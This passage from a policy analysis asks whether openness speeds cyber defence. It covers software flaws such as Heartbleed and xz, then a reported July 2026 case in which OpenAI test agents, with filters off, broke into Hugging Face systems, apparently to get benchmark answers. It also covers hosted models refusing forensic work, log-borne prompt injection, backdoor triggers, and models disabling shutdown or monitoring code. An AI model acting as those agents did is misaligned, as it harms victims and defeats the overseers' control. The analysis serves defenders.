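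Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL's developers included it in a release in March 2012, and two teams found it independently in the spring of 2014. One of them, Codenomicon, found it while working on its own testing tools, so reading the source was not the only way to find it. In *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, Wheeler and Khakimov cited Heartbleed as evidence that some widely used open source programs receive less security analysis than their importance calls for. Many large sites installed the repair within days, but progress then slowed, and operators also had to replace encryption keys that attackers might have stolen.

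Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. The feature that caused it had been in public code since 2013. Attackers were using the flaw by 1 December, nine days before Apache released the first fixed version. That version did not fully solve the problem, and Apache issued several more within the month.

Installing the fix was difficult because few people had chosen to use Log4j directly. An application might use one component that relied on another that relied on Log4j, so several maintainers might have to release updates before the application was safe. The flaw affected more than 35,000 packages, or about 8% of Maven Central, the main repository of Java components, whereas the median security notice affects less than 0.1%. About 18,500 packages had to update twice because the first fix was incomplete.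 Outsiders could use the source code to analyse the flaw and suggest workarounds, but organisations could not use it to find out where they were running Log4j.

The flaw in xz was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, gained the trust of its maintainer and then released versions that contained a hidden way into some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed in March 2024 that logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and alerted other developers before the new versions reached most of the widely used Linux releases.

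Openness let Jia Tan, a stranger, become a trusted maintainer, but it also let Freund investigate another project's software without asking anyone. Freund found the backdoor while looking into a performance problem, not while reviewing the code for security. Jia Tan had put part of the backdoor only in the files that distributions downloaded, so a careful reader of the public repository would have missed it. Li and Paxson had warned in 2017 that a subtle backdoor would probably survive for a long time. This one lasted only five weeks, largely because it slowed down logins and Freund wanted to know why.

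### AI and the limits of repair capacity

AI has since made it much easier to find flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects figures that AI companies and software developers had published by the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them rated high-severity. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. By comparison, Project Zero's figures for 2019 to 2021 include ten Mozilla bugs.

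Searching software for flaws with an AI model costs little. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an open source operating system, and reported several dozen findings. If that means between 24 and 48, each finding cost at most about $420 to $830 on average. That covers running the model, but not checking the findings or writing, reviewing and releasing fixes.

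Pesoli and colleagues separate those costs in a simple formula:

cost per accepted finding = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

Here G is the cost of generating reports, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing a fix with its tests, and T the cost of the maintainers' review and release work. N is the number of reports, and s is the share that are real security flaws. In the two-week Firefox search, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws, so s was about 20%.

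Suppose, as an example with invented costs, that the 112 reports cost $20,000 to generate and $16,800 to check, and that fixing the 22 genuine flaws and releasing the fixes costs another $33,000. The total is about $3,170 per genuine flaw. If generating the reports becomes ten times cheaper, that falls to about $2,350, a saving of about a quarter. The remaining cost is mostly skilled labour.

A small project may not have enough people for that work. Pesoli and colleagues assume that a report takes between half an hour and two hours to check, so 112 reports would take 56 to 224 hours. A volunteer with five hours a week would need 11 to 45 weeks to check them all, before fixing anything. Rejecting a plausible but false report can also take a long time, because the maintainer may have to work out how an unfamiliar part of the code works.

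Many projects were already behind on fixes before this wave of reports. In Liu and colleagues' data from September 2023, 17% of the flaws had a public report but no fix, often in small projects with little activity. With AI, such projects can now receive more reports without having more people to review them.

Mozilla could handle far more because its engineers connected the model to existing testing tools, which generated test cases and removed duplicates, and then passed the results through the normal process of triage, patch checking and release. In 2025, Google, another large developer, paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reports of flaws, over 40% more than the year before. AI can also draft patches and tests, which should reduce some of the work. Pesoli and colleagues still expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to reviewing and releasing fixes, especially in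 open source projects that rely on unpaid maintainers.

The figures from Firefox and OpenBSD show that AI can produce findings faster than a project with a few volunteers could check them, and that a well-funded project can keep up by investing in the whole process. They cover only two projects, so they do not establish how quickly such backlogs are growing in general. Public source code makes these searches easier for outsiders, but projects still need funding for the repairs.

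Attackers also benefit when analysis becomes easier. The security company VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that were first known to be exploited in 2025, and attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day they were officially published. If AI also helps attackers turn a public fix into an attack more quickly, the median gap of 38 days between fix and disclosure becomes more dangerous. Anderson's equivalence result assumes that someone fixes every flaw at once, and a growing backlog makes that assumption less realistic.

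### Which parts of the exposure window openness shortened

The best evidence concerns the speed of repair. Sridhar and colleagues estimated that open source software was repaired five to nine days sooner, Arora and colleagues also found faster repair using different data, and Linux has the shortest average repair time in Project Zero's figures. None of these findings isolates the effect of publishing the source code. Nobody has developed the same program both openly and in secret to compare the two, and Linux's speed may be due in large part to the many companies that pay people to work on it.

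Evidence that openness sped up detection is much weaker. Sridhar and colleagues found that a new flaw came to light every 4.6 days in open source systems and every 4.8 days in proprietary ones. Schryen found no difference between the two in how discoveries developed over time. These rates depend on how many flaws each program contains as well as on how hard people look for them, so similar rates don't rule out a benefit from openness. But Heartbleed and Log4Shell were not found early, even though so many organisations depended on the affected software that these flaws should have been among the easiest for public reviewers to catch.

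None of these studies measured analysis or containment separately. Freund's investigation and the workarounds for Log4Shell suggest that outsiders can do both faster when they have the source code, but no comparison with closed software shows how much time this saves.

Openness has shown the least benefit in getting fixes adopted. Open-source developers often publish a fix weeks before users can easily install it, and maintainers of downstream products must then update them. In a rough calculation that combines figures from different studies, if a repair takes 39 days and the fix then takes 181 days to reach a phone (the median that Shehada and Qian found), finishing the repair five days sooner shortens the total by about 2%.

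The first premise, that openness sped up defence in software, is therefore only partly supported. Well-maintained open source projects have fixed known flaws somewhat faster than most closed source vendors, but the studies do not show that their users were safe sooner. Getting users to adopt fixes is harder for open-weight models, because they lack the established channels through which Linux distributions deliver patches.

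## Investigating an attack with an open-weight model: Hugging Face, July 2026

Studies of software cannot show whether open-weight models help people respond to AI incidents, so this section looks at the best-documented case so far, Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems, probably to find the solutions to problems they were being tested on. Hugging Face's staff cut the agents off without knowing whose they were, and then had to work out what the agents had done.

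### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

On 27 July, Hugging Face released a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The reconstruction covers about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, according to its summary as reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to the technology company noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

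Most of the actions failed, and records of the successful ones were mixed in with the failures in the logs of several systems. At two minutes per action, one analyst would need about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read everything. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the blogger skybrian quotes the company as calling reconstruction by hand "impractical".

To build a timeline, the investigators combined Hugging Face's own logs with the agents' logs, some of which the company had retrieved from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion. They could see what each command in the agents' logs had reached by matching it to the traces in Hugging Face's logs.

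Much of this material was unreadable at first because the agents had split many of their payloads (the code and data they sent) into pieces, compressed them and encrypted them. The investigators had to reassemble the pieces and reproduce the encryption key before they could read the contents and extract indicators of compromise. These are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as web addresses, file names or fragments of code. Responders search their other machines for the same traces to find out how far an intrusion has spread.

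The team also had to list every password, key and access token that the agents had touched, because an intruder can use a stolen credential to return until someone revokes it. According to noze's summary of the timeline, a plain scan of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and decoding the logs found four times as many. This difference measures the value of decoding, but not how GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did much of it, compares with a closed model or with an analyst who wrote the decoding program unaided.

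Finally, the investigators had to separate real damage from decoys. They concluded that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, which appeared to contain test problems and solutions. The agents had also gained the ability to change the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. Some of these checks used ordinary forensic methods, such as comparing the digital fingerprints of published software with the expected ones. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits. For example, some data may have left the company's systems even if the logs show no bulk copying.

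Telling real damage from decoys was harder on the affected machines themselves. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code there that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the team struggled to tell the two apart and rebuilt any system it had doubts about. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem, writes for the security training organisation SANS that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. AI-assisted analysis could sort the log entries, but it did not give the team enough confidence to keep every machine that might have been clean.

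### What the hosted models refused

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July did not name the commercial models that had blocked its requests, but its later timeline did. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Opus's safeguards blocked requests to examine the attack logs. Neither article gives a refusal rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the investigation the hosted models could have completed.

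As noze explains, the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Forensic work is especially likely to trigger such safeguards because the investigator has to submit attack commands in bulk. Someone who asks a general question about network security might never encounter the problem.

The agents had not faced this obstacle. In a passage that skybrian quotes, Hugging Face explains that OpenAI had switched off its production safety filters for the test and reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. The defenders were also using closed models, but with the safeguards on.

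### What GLM-5.2 contributed

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June (Fortune, 2026), about three weeks before the attack began. They ran the chip maker Nvidia's quantised version on Hugging Face's own hardware. Quantising a model stores its weights with less precision, so it needs less memory but is usually somewhat less accurate. The team used GLM-5.2 to work out the encryption scheme, decode the payloads and build an interface for browsing the agents' activity.

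Hugging Face said that running AI analysis agents over the whole log let it do in hours what would usually take days. It said this on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, and the full timeline appeared 11 days later. Some of those 11 days must have been spent writing, checking and consulting OpenAI, which contributed to the document, but by "hours" Hugging Face probably meant a first pass through the log rather than the finished investigation.

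GLM-5.2 shortened the analysis phase of the exposure window. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts, and its staff had contained it by disabling the affected component and cutting off the agents' network access. EconoTimes notes that Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented GLM-5.2 as helping to resolve the crisis, whereas Hugging Face's timeline puts the model's work after containment.

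Faster analysis can still shorten the period of exposure at that stage, because a system is not safe while stolen credentials still work. Some evidence suggests that Hugging Face moved quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI asked it to help revoke Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The list that investigators compiled with GLM-5.2 may have made this possible. But the company had also begun replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which could have covered many of the stolen ones without the list.

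### Freedom from refusal and control of the evidence

Because Hugging Face ran an open-weight model itself, no provider could block its requests and the evidence stayed on its own systems. With some tools, responders get only one of these benefits.

| Tool | Can a provider block the request? | Does evidence leave the responder's systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with ordinary filters | Yes | Yes |
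| Hosted model through vetted access | Yes, but it should happen less often | Usually |
| Open-weight model run by an outside company | Depends on the company | Yes |
| Open-weight model on the responder's hardware | No | No |

Avoiding refusals is part of the third of the five mechanisms, working without a vendor's permission, and it probably accounts for most of the time saved. But it also depended on the choice of model, because a local model can still be trained to refuse requests. GLM-5.2 suited the task partly because its safeguards are loose in this area. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that they allow help with developing exploits. An open-weight model with stricter training might have refused some of the same requests, at least until someone retrained it.

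Keeping the evidence in-house is an example of the fourth mechanism, private local use. It probably saved Hugging Face little time, since the company tried outside providers first and confidentiality does not seem to have delayed the work. Hugging Face's statement that no attacker data or credentials left its environment presumably applies only to the GLM-5.2 analysis, because a provider has to receive a request before it can block it.

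The second mechanism, the ability to change a model, played a small part. Because Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.2, Nvidia could publish a version that needs less memory, and Hugging Face could then use it. That made the model cheaper to run, but it is not the kind of outside repair that supporters of openness usually have in mind. Hugging Face also shared knowledge, the fifth mechanism, by publishing its timeline for other defenders, though this did not require an open model. The investigation did not depend on the first mechanism, outsiders inspecting how GLM-5.2 works.

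### How much of the gain came from openness

The comparison of hours with days is between AI-assisted analysis and the usual methods, not between GLM-5.2 and the best closed alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analysis takes 10 hours with GLM-5.2, 100 hours by hand and 8 hours with a closed model that accepts the requests. Using GLM-5.2 would save 90 hours for a team whose only alternative is manual work, but would add two hours for a team that already has access to the closed model.

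Hugging Face was closer to the first position in mid-July, though not entirely in it, because the hosted models had refused much of the work but not all. It has since joined OpenAI's access scheme for defenders, so it would have better alternatives in another incident. Nobody has published a measured comparison of these options on the July logs.

Schneier's extract shows that the investigation also relied on evidence no model could have supplied, because the reconstruction was based on the agents' logs from the outside machine. Without them, GLM-5.2 would have had only Hugging Face's own records. Another victim with the same model but without the attacker's logs might have learned much less.

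Even with those logs, Hugging Face saw only part of what had happened. Its timeline describes the work of a single agent, but METR and Redwood Research later counted about 700 in the attack, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face probably could not have learned the rest with a more capable forensic model, because OpenAI held much of the relevant evidence.

Hugging Face is also an interested party, because it hosts open models and its customers include companies that want to run them. On 20 July, four days after the first disclosure, its staff published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting an open model for cyber defence that used the incident as its main argument. This interest does not make the account false, and the company also reported unflattering details, such as alerts that its systems had raised but not treated as urgent enough. But the estimate of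 the time saved, which nobody else has checked, deserves more caution than the description of the attack.

By late August, four accounts of the incident were available, including the inquiry by METR and Redwood. Breached.company (2026), a blog about data breaches, found that they agreed on the forensics and corrected the idea that there was a single agent. This agreement makes it more likely that Hugging Face's investigators, working with GLM-5.2, reconstructed the agents' actions accurately, but it doesn't show how long the same work would have taken with another tool.

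Few organisations have Hugging Face's resources. Its staff work with open-weight models every day and had the hardware to deploy a large one during an emergency. In the comments on the company's disclosure, one reader asked whether responders without a server full of high-end chips could do anything similar. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Neither offered test results, and a firm that had to buy the machines and learn to use them during an attack could easily lose as much time as it hoped to save.

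### Other responders and tests of open models

Security organisations soon issued advice based on the case. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, recommended that companies have a vetted open-weight model ready before an incident, much as they might keep a response firm on retainer. In his article for SANS, Lee argued that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended testing commercial models on real malicious material in advance and also keeping a local option.

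These recommendations seem sensible, but they add little independent evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's briefing, which Lee co-wrote, drew on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders. The Storm Center worked from the two companies' public statements. All three respond to the same refusals, so they should not count as three separate cases in which an open-weight model rescued an investigation.

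Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at SANS and writes from longer experience, gives several reasons for using local models in *When Frontier Models Say No*: they keep data private, cost less when there is a lot of material to process, and are free of commercial providers' content restrictions and rate limits. She thinks the leading commercial models are usually the best available, and advises against relying on local ones alone. An investigator can often move the same workflow between local and commercial models. Her course is about using local models for forensics, so she too has an interest, but her position is more moderate than much of the commentary on the July case.

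Before the attack, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models on benchmarks for security investigation and for finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry's test is more relevant to forensic work than Semgrep's. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes both results as competitive on specific tasks.

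Government evaluators, who used broader tests, found a larger gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed with CAISI on short tasks but found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. AISI concluded that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time of testing, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

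Most of these government tests measure skill at attacking, such as building a working exploit, rather than the ability to reconstruct an intrusion. The two skills overlap, because someone who can write an encoded payload can often decode one. But an investigator also has to keep thousands of events in order, notice what is missing from a log and admit uncertainty, and a model can be good at exploits without being good at any of these. A model several months behind the frontier was also apparently good enough for Hugging Face's investigation.

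An attacker could also hide instructions in the logs or files that a forensic model reads, to make it ignore evidence or misuse its tools. CAISI tried publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It judged the model probably more robust than other open-weight models. A new attack designed for a particular target might still work, so it is safer to give the model a copy of the evidence and no ability to change live systems.

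Smaller open-weight models can handle narrower tasks. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, had several of them classify commands for PowerShell, a Windows tool that administrators and attackers both use. Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed* reports that Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, caught 99.5% of the malicious commands. About 79% of the commands it flagged were malicious, and it failed to give a usable label for 5.7% of the samples.

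Those results would probably look worse on real logs, where harmless events greatly outnumber malicious ones. In a log of 10,000 events, 100 of them malicious, a model that caught all 100 but also flagged a quarter of the harmless events would produce 2,575 alerts. Fewer than 4% of those alerts would be genuine. In benchmark tests of log investigation, both open and closed models have often reported ordinary activity as attacks, and the largest models have not always done better than smaller or open-weight ones.

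False alarms matter even more when the intruder is an AI agent. Lee describes the July logs as full of agents' monologues and code that only looked like an attack, and warns responders to expect evidence partly fabricated by an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests using AI to filter out such material before an analyst sees it, which means relying on one language model to detect another's fabrications. Both also advise rebuilding from clean copies, which requires no AI model, instead of trying to settle every doubtful case.

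## Vetted access to closed models as the alternative

Hugging Face's investigators needed a capable model that would accept attack logs. They found one with open weights, but a closed model with fewer refusals might have worked as well. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such models to defenders who pass their checks, which reduces responders' need for open weights to the extent that these programs work.

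### How the two schemes work

OpenAI opened its scheme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company decided to check the person making a request because a developer and an intruder can make the same one. In May it began rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security work (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The scheme was running before the July attack, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only afterwards.

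The scheme now goes by the name Daybreak. OpenAI intends its first tier, Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, and its second, Daybreak Red, for authorised attack testing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response. These are the tiers that a responder would normally need:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Anthropic's Defense Access |
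|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals, companies and governments | Individuals and organisations |
| What the provider checks | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Identity or business registration, type of security work and account security |
| What approval unlocks | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer blocks on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
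| Work for customers | Not allowed | Needs separate approval |
| Data retention | Approval does not include zero retention | Required, with an exception for some organisations |

Approval does not always reduce refusals on the best model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, so a responder who wants fewer refusals has to use an earlier model such as GPT-6 Sol or qualify for Daybreak Red. Access is also off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects. A team that discovers this during an attack will lose time.

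Anthropic's two higher tiers are for organisations that attack systems with permission. An in-house testing team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and supply evidence such as professional certificates. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier, which covers systems like power grids.

Some uses remain off limits at every level of access. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI prohibits unauthorised testing and data theft. Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate requests refused.

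Incident responders may run into those remaining blocks more often than other approved users. Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), lists command-and-control infrastructure, which intruders use to direct compromised machines, among the activities still blocked. The agents in the July attack hid their command and control inside ordinary public services, according to SANS, so the investigators had to study this kind of material. The ban is on building such systems, but a filter may not reliably distinguish building one from analysing one.

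### Data retention and the August revocations

Many companies with sensitive data arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic excluded these companies from its scheme in spring 2026. In April, it described them as "not currently eligible" in its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, and referred them to a sales representative. By July, customers of Anthropic's programming interface could become eligible by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on, but their security work then no longer had zero retention.

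Anthropic still requires data retention by default so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can now use the scheme internally with zero retention. Anthropic is also introducing a third option, described in its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. This option was not yet generally available at the start of December 2026.

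OpenAI approves zero retention separately from vetted access. It applies extra checks to individual cyber model requests from customers with zero retention, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A responder with both approvals may therefore have some requests blocked that would have gone through with retention on.

OpenAI removed some users' access in August, according to its support pages. SC Media's *Rejoice In The Nostalgia* summarises a TechCrunch report in which five security researchers, all living outside the US and Europe, said they had suddenly lost access. OpenAI attributes the removals to a technical issue in its verification process, calls this "our error" and apologises. By 20 August, it had posted instructions for reapplying, with a warning that a new application might not succeed.

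Independent researchers learned that they could lose a tool without having broken any rule. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The notice concerns individual Daybreak Blue accounts, so it is not evidence that organisations lost access. Five cases also do not show that OpenAI singled out particular regions, although it does not offer Daybreak everywhere.

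### Replaying the July response with approval in place

If Hugging Face had held approval under both schemes when the attack began on 9 July, it would probably have avoided most, but not all, of the refusals. In July, Anthropic's scheme covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, so approval would have helped with Opus but not with Fable, the other model that had refused much of the forensic work. With Opus or an OpenAI model, the investigators could probably have decoded the payloads and built the timeline about as quickly as they did with GLM-5.2.

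They would have needed approval in advance. In October, Anthropic still aimed to answer applications within seven business days. Its target for Defense Access is now two days, which would still have taken up most of the three days Hugging Face took to report its first results.

Hugging Face would also have had to send the evidence outside its own systems. It could have tried to remove passwords and keys from the logs first, but its plain scan missed about three quarters of the exposed secrets. If it had used that scan to redact the logs automatically, the provider would still have received the missed secrets in encoded form, and the model would have decoded them on the provider's servers.

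Hugging Face did not know at the time that OpenAI, one of the two providers, was responsible for the attack. If it had analysed the logs with OpenAI's service, it would have given the evidence to the company whose models had broken in. OpenAI might then have matched the logs to its own test and alerted Hugging Face sooner, but few victims would knowingly let the company responsible for an attack host their investigation.

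A large volume of attack commands might also have triggered a suspension. Under OpenAI's current rules for its cyber models, automated systems can cut off access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If an organisation has not given its users separate identifiers, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. It lasts seven days unless support staff lift it earlier. OpenAI expects to flag only a small portion of traffic, but that portion could easily include a victim's logs.

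Vetted access would also have given the intruders another credential to steal. The agents were already taking credentials, and a key to a vetted account gives access to a model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic now makes Defense Access customers replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys. The July attack lasted five days, so a key under the seven-day rule could have remained valid throughout.

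Some obstacles had nothing to do with the choice of model. SANS reports that nobody on call received a page when the alerts fired over the weekend. Whichever model it used, the team would also have had to replace credentials and rebuild systems. Vetted access would have solved the problem that made Hugging Face switch models, but it would have given the company less control over its evidence and no guarantee of uninterrupted service.

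### The June export controls

A government may also force a provider to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

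Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Customers could not read the order because the government had not published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

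The department later allowed release to certain trusted partners and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The agents' attack on Hugging Face started just over a week later.

The controls lasted 18 days, or about 5% of the year. The order named only Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's newest models, so a company attacked during that time would have lost those two but could still have used other closed models. Anthropic's vetted access scheme did not yet include either model, so defenders relying on it could have continued using Opus. The interruption would have most hurt teams that had built their response around a single model.

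The models also came back with a new safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic had added to block attempts at exploitation, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. So a team that had tested its forensic workflow in early June would have been wise to test it again in July.

A downloaded open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way, but a government could still forbid companies to use it. Approval from a second closed provider also offers some protection, but a broader order could affect both providers, especially if both are American.

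### What the open option costs

According to SANS, the most common question from security leaders in a debrief on the July attack was whether every company should host its own open-weight model. SANS recommends that most companies instead pay an outside provider to run a suitable model and connect to it through a simple harness that also works with other models. It adds that teams should approve the arrangement in advance, because setting up capacity takes weeks.

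Renting a server is cheaper than buying one for teams that investigate only occasionally. Suppose, with invented prices, that a server able to run a large open-weight model costs $300,000 and lasts four years, and that renting an equivalent machine costs $30 an hour. Buying costs $75,000 a year before electricity and staff, enough to pay for 2,500 hours of rental. A team that runs two 100-hour investigations a year would spend only $6,000 on renting.

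But renting gives up some of the control that makes open weights attractive. If the team rents a machine and installs the model itself, it still chooses the model and its settings, but the evidence is stored in someone else's data centre. If it pays a company to run the model, that company receives the evidence and may add its own filters. The team can still switch to another company offering the same weights, which is impossible when only one provider has the model.

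Staff time is harder to rent. Someone has to install the model, connect it to the organisation's logs, check that it still works after each update, and teach analysts how to use it. The provider does much of this work for a hosted model. SANS, which sells training in these skills, points to Protocol SIFT, a free framework that connects AI agents to more than 200 forensic tools. It is still a proof of concept, so a small team should not expect to install it during an emergency and rely on the results.

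Any model can also be confidently wrong, and checking only a sample of its output gives limited protection. Suppose a model had misread one of the roughly 6,280 clusters in the July reconstruction, and that cluster revealed a crucial stolen credential. An analyst who checked 200 clusters at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding the error. It is safer to require a log entry for every claim and have people check every conclusion the recovery depends on.

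Closed models have this problem too. SANS reports that the security company 1Password's Off-By-1 Labs asked two leading models with strong cyber skills to write thousands of patches for six recently disclosed flaws. More than half of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or did both. The flaws were complex, and writing a patch is a different task from reading logs, but the result is a reason to check a vetted model's work as carefully as an open one's.

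Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could make a model behave normally until a trigger appears. For example, the model might ignore any log entry that contains a certain server address. SANS advises testing for hidden behaviour before relying on a model, and reports that Hugging Face acknowledged it had not yet done this testing.

Such tests provide only partial reassurance. If a model passes 1,000 random tests, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of similar inputs. But a model that reacts only to one server address would pass all of them unless the tester happened to include that address. GLM-5.2's resistance to publicly known hijacking attempts is useful evidence about attacks by outsiders, but it doesn't rule out a trigger learned in training.

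Responders can also only partly check a model's origin. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but not what the training data contained. Hugging Face ran Nvidia's compressed version of a model from Z.ai, so it had to trust an American company's changes as well as a Chinese company's training. It would have had to trust both companies even if they were in the same country, but a responder investigating a suspected state attack may have particular reason to avoid a model developed under that state's jurisdiction.

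The responder can inspect even less of a closed model and has to rely on the provider's testing, contract and reputation. The responder can cut off a local model's network access, so hidden behaviour could distort the analysis but could not send the evidence elsewhere. Comparing the local model's conclusions with those of a model from an unrelated developer would also make some distortions easier to notice.

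### A large firm, a small hospital and a government team

| | Vetted closed model | Open-weight model on own hardware | Rented open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Good main tool if the contract covers sensitive logs | Affordable backup | Useful for extra capacity |
| Small hospital | Practical, but patient data needs care | Usually too expensive to maintain | Practical backup, with the same concern about data |
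| Government team | Depends on the country and the type of work | Often the best choice for secret material | Only if the host meets official security rules |

A large firm can afford to get approval from two closed-model providers, negotiate over data retention, and keep a tested open-weight model for material that must stay in-house. The main risk is that a backup nobody has used for a year may not work when needed. The firm should periodically run the same past incident through all its models and compare the results.

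A small hospital could qualify for Defense Access, because Anthropic includes operators of critical infrastructure among the programme's intended users. The hospital could also seek subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though OpenAI does not guarantee it. The duty to protect patients' records may be a bigger obstacle than money, because those records could appear in the logs of any system an intruder had reached.

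In practice, the hospital would probably call an outside response firm, so the firm's access would matter more than the hospital's. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using the scheme on customers' systems, and aims to decide within about a week. OpenAI does not allow firms to use Daybreak for customers and directs them to a partner programme. A response firm could instead bring its own open-weight model, which would spare the hospital the cost of hardware. When it signs the contract, the hospital should ask whether the firm can do this.

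Government teams face the most varied conditions. OpenAI has a separate application route for governments. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in *Cyber Verification Program* that it would be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share access. A civilian agency that protects hospitals might therefore gain approval more easily than a police cyber unit in the same country.

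Governments outside the United States also have to plan for the possibility of another order like the one in June, so an open-weight model is a valuable backup even if they normally use a closed one. They may reject a Chinese model because of its origin and accept a less capable alternative. A team working on a network with no outside connection cannot use an ordinary hosted service, so it mainly has to choose which weights it trusts enough to install.

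## Investigating the model that misbehaved

Investigators studying a model that misbehaved want to know why it acted as it did and whether it would do so again. The reason affects which fix is needed. Suppose an agent has deleted code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating such cases, argues that a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough if the model was merely confused. If the model knew that its developer would object, it will probably get around the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive controls.

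A model's action alone rarely shows why the model took it. The article lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, although they had been instructed to allow shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

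### The evidence an investigator needs

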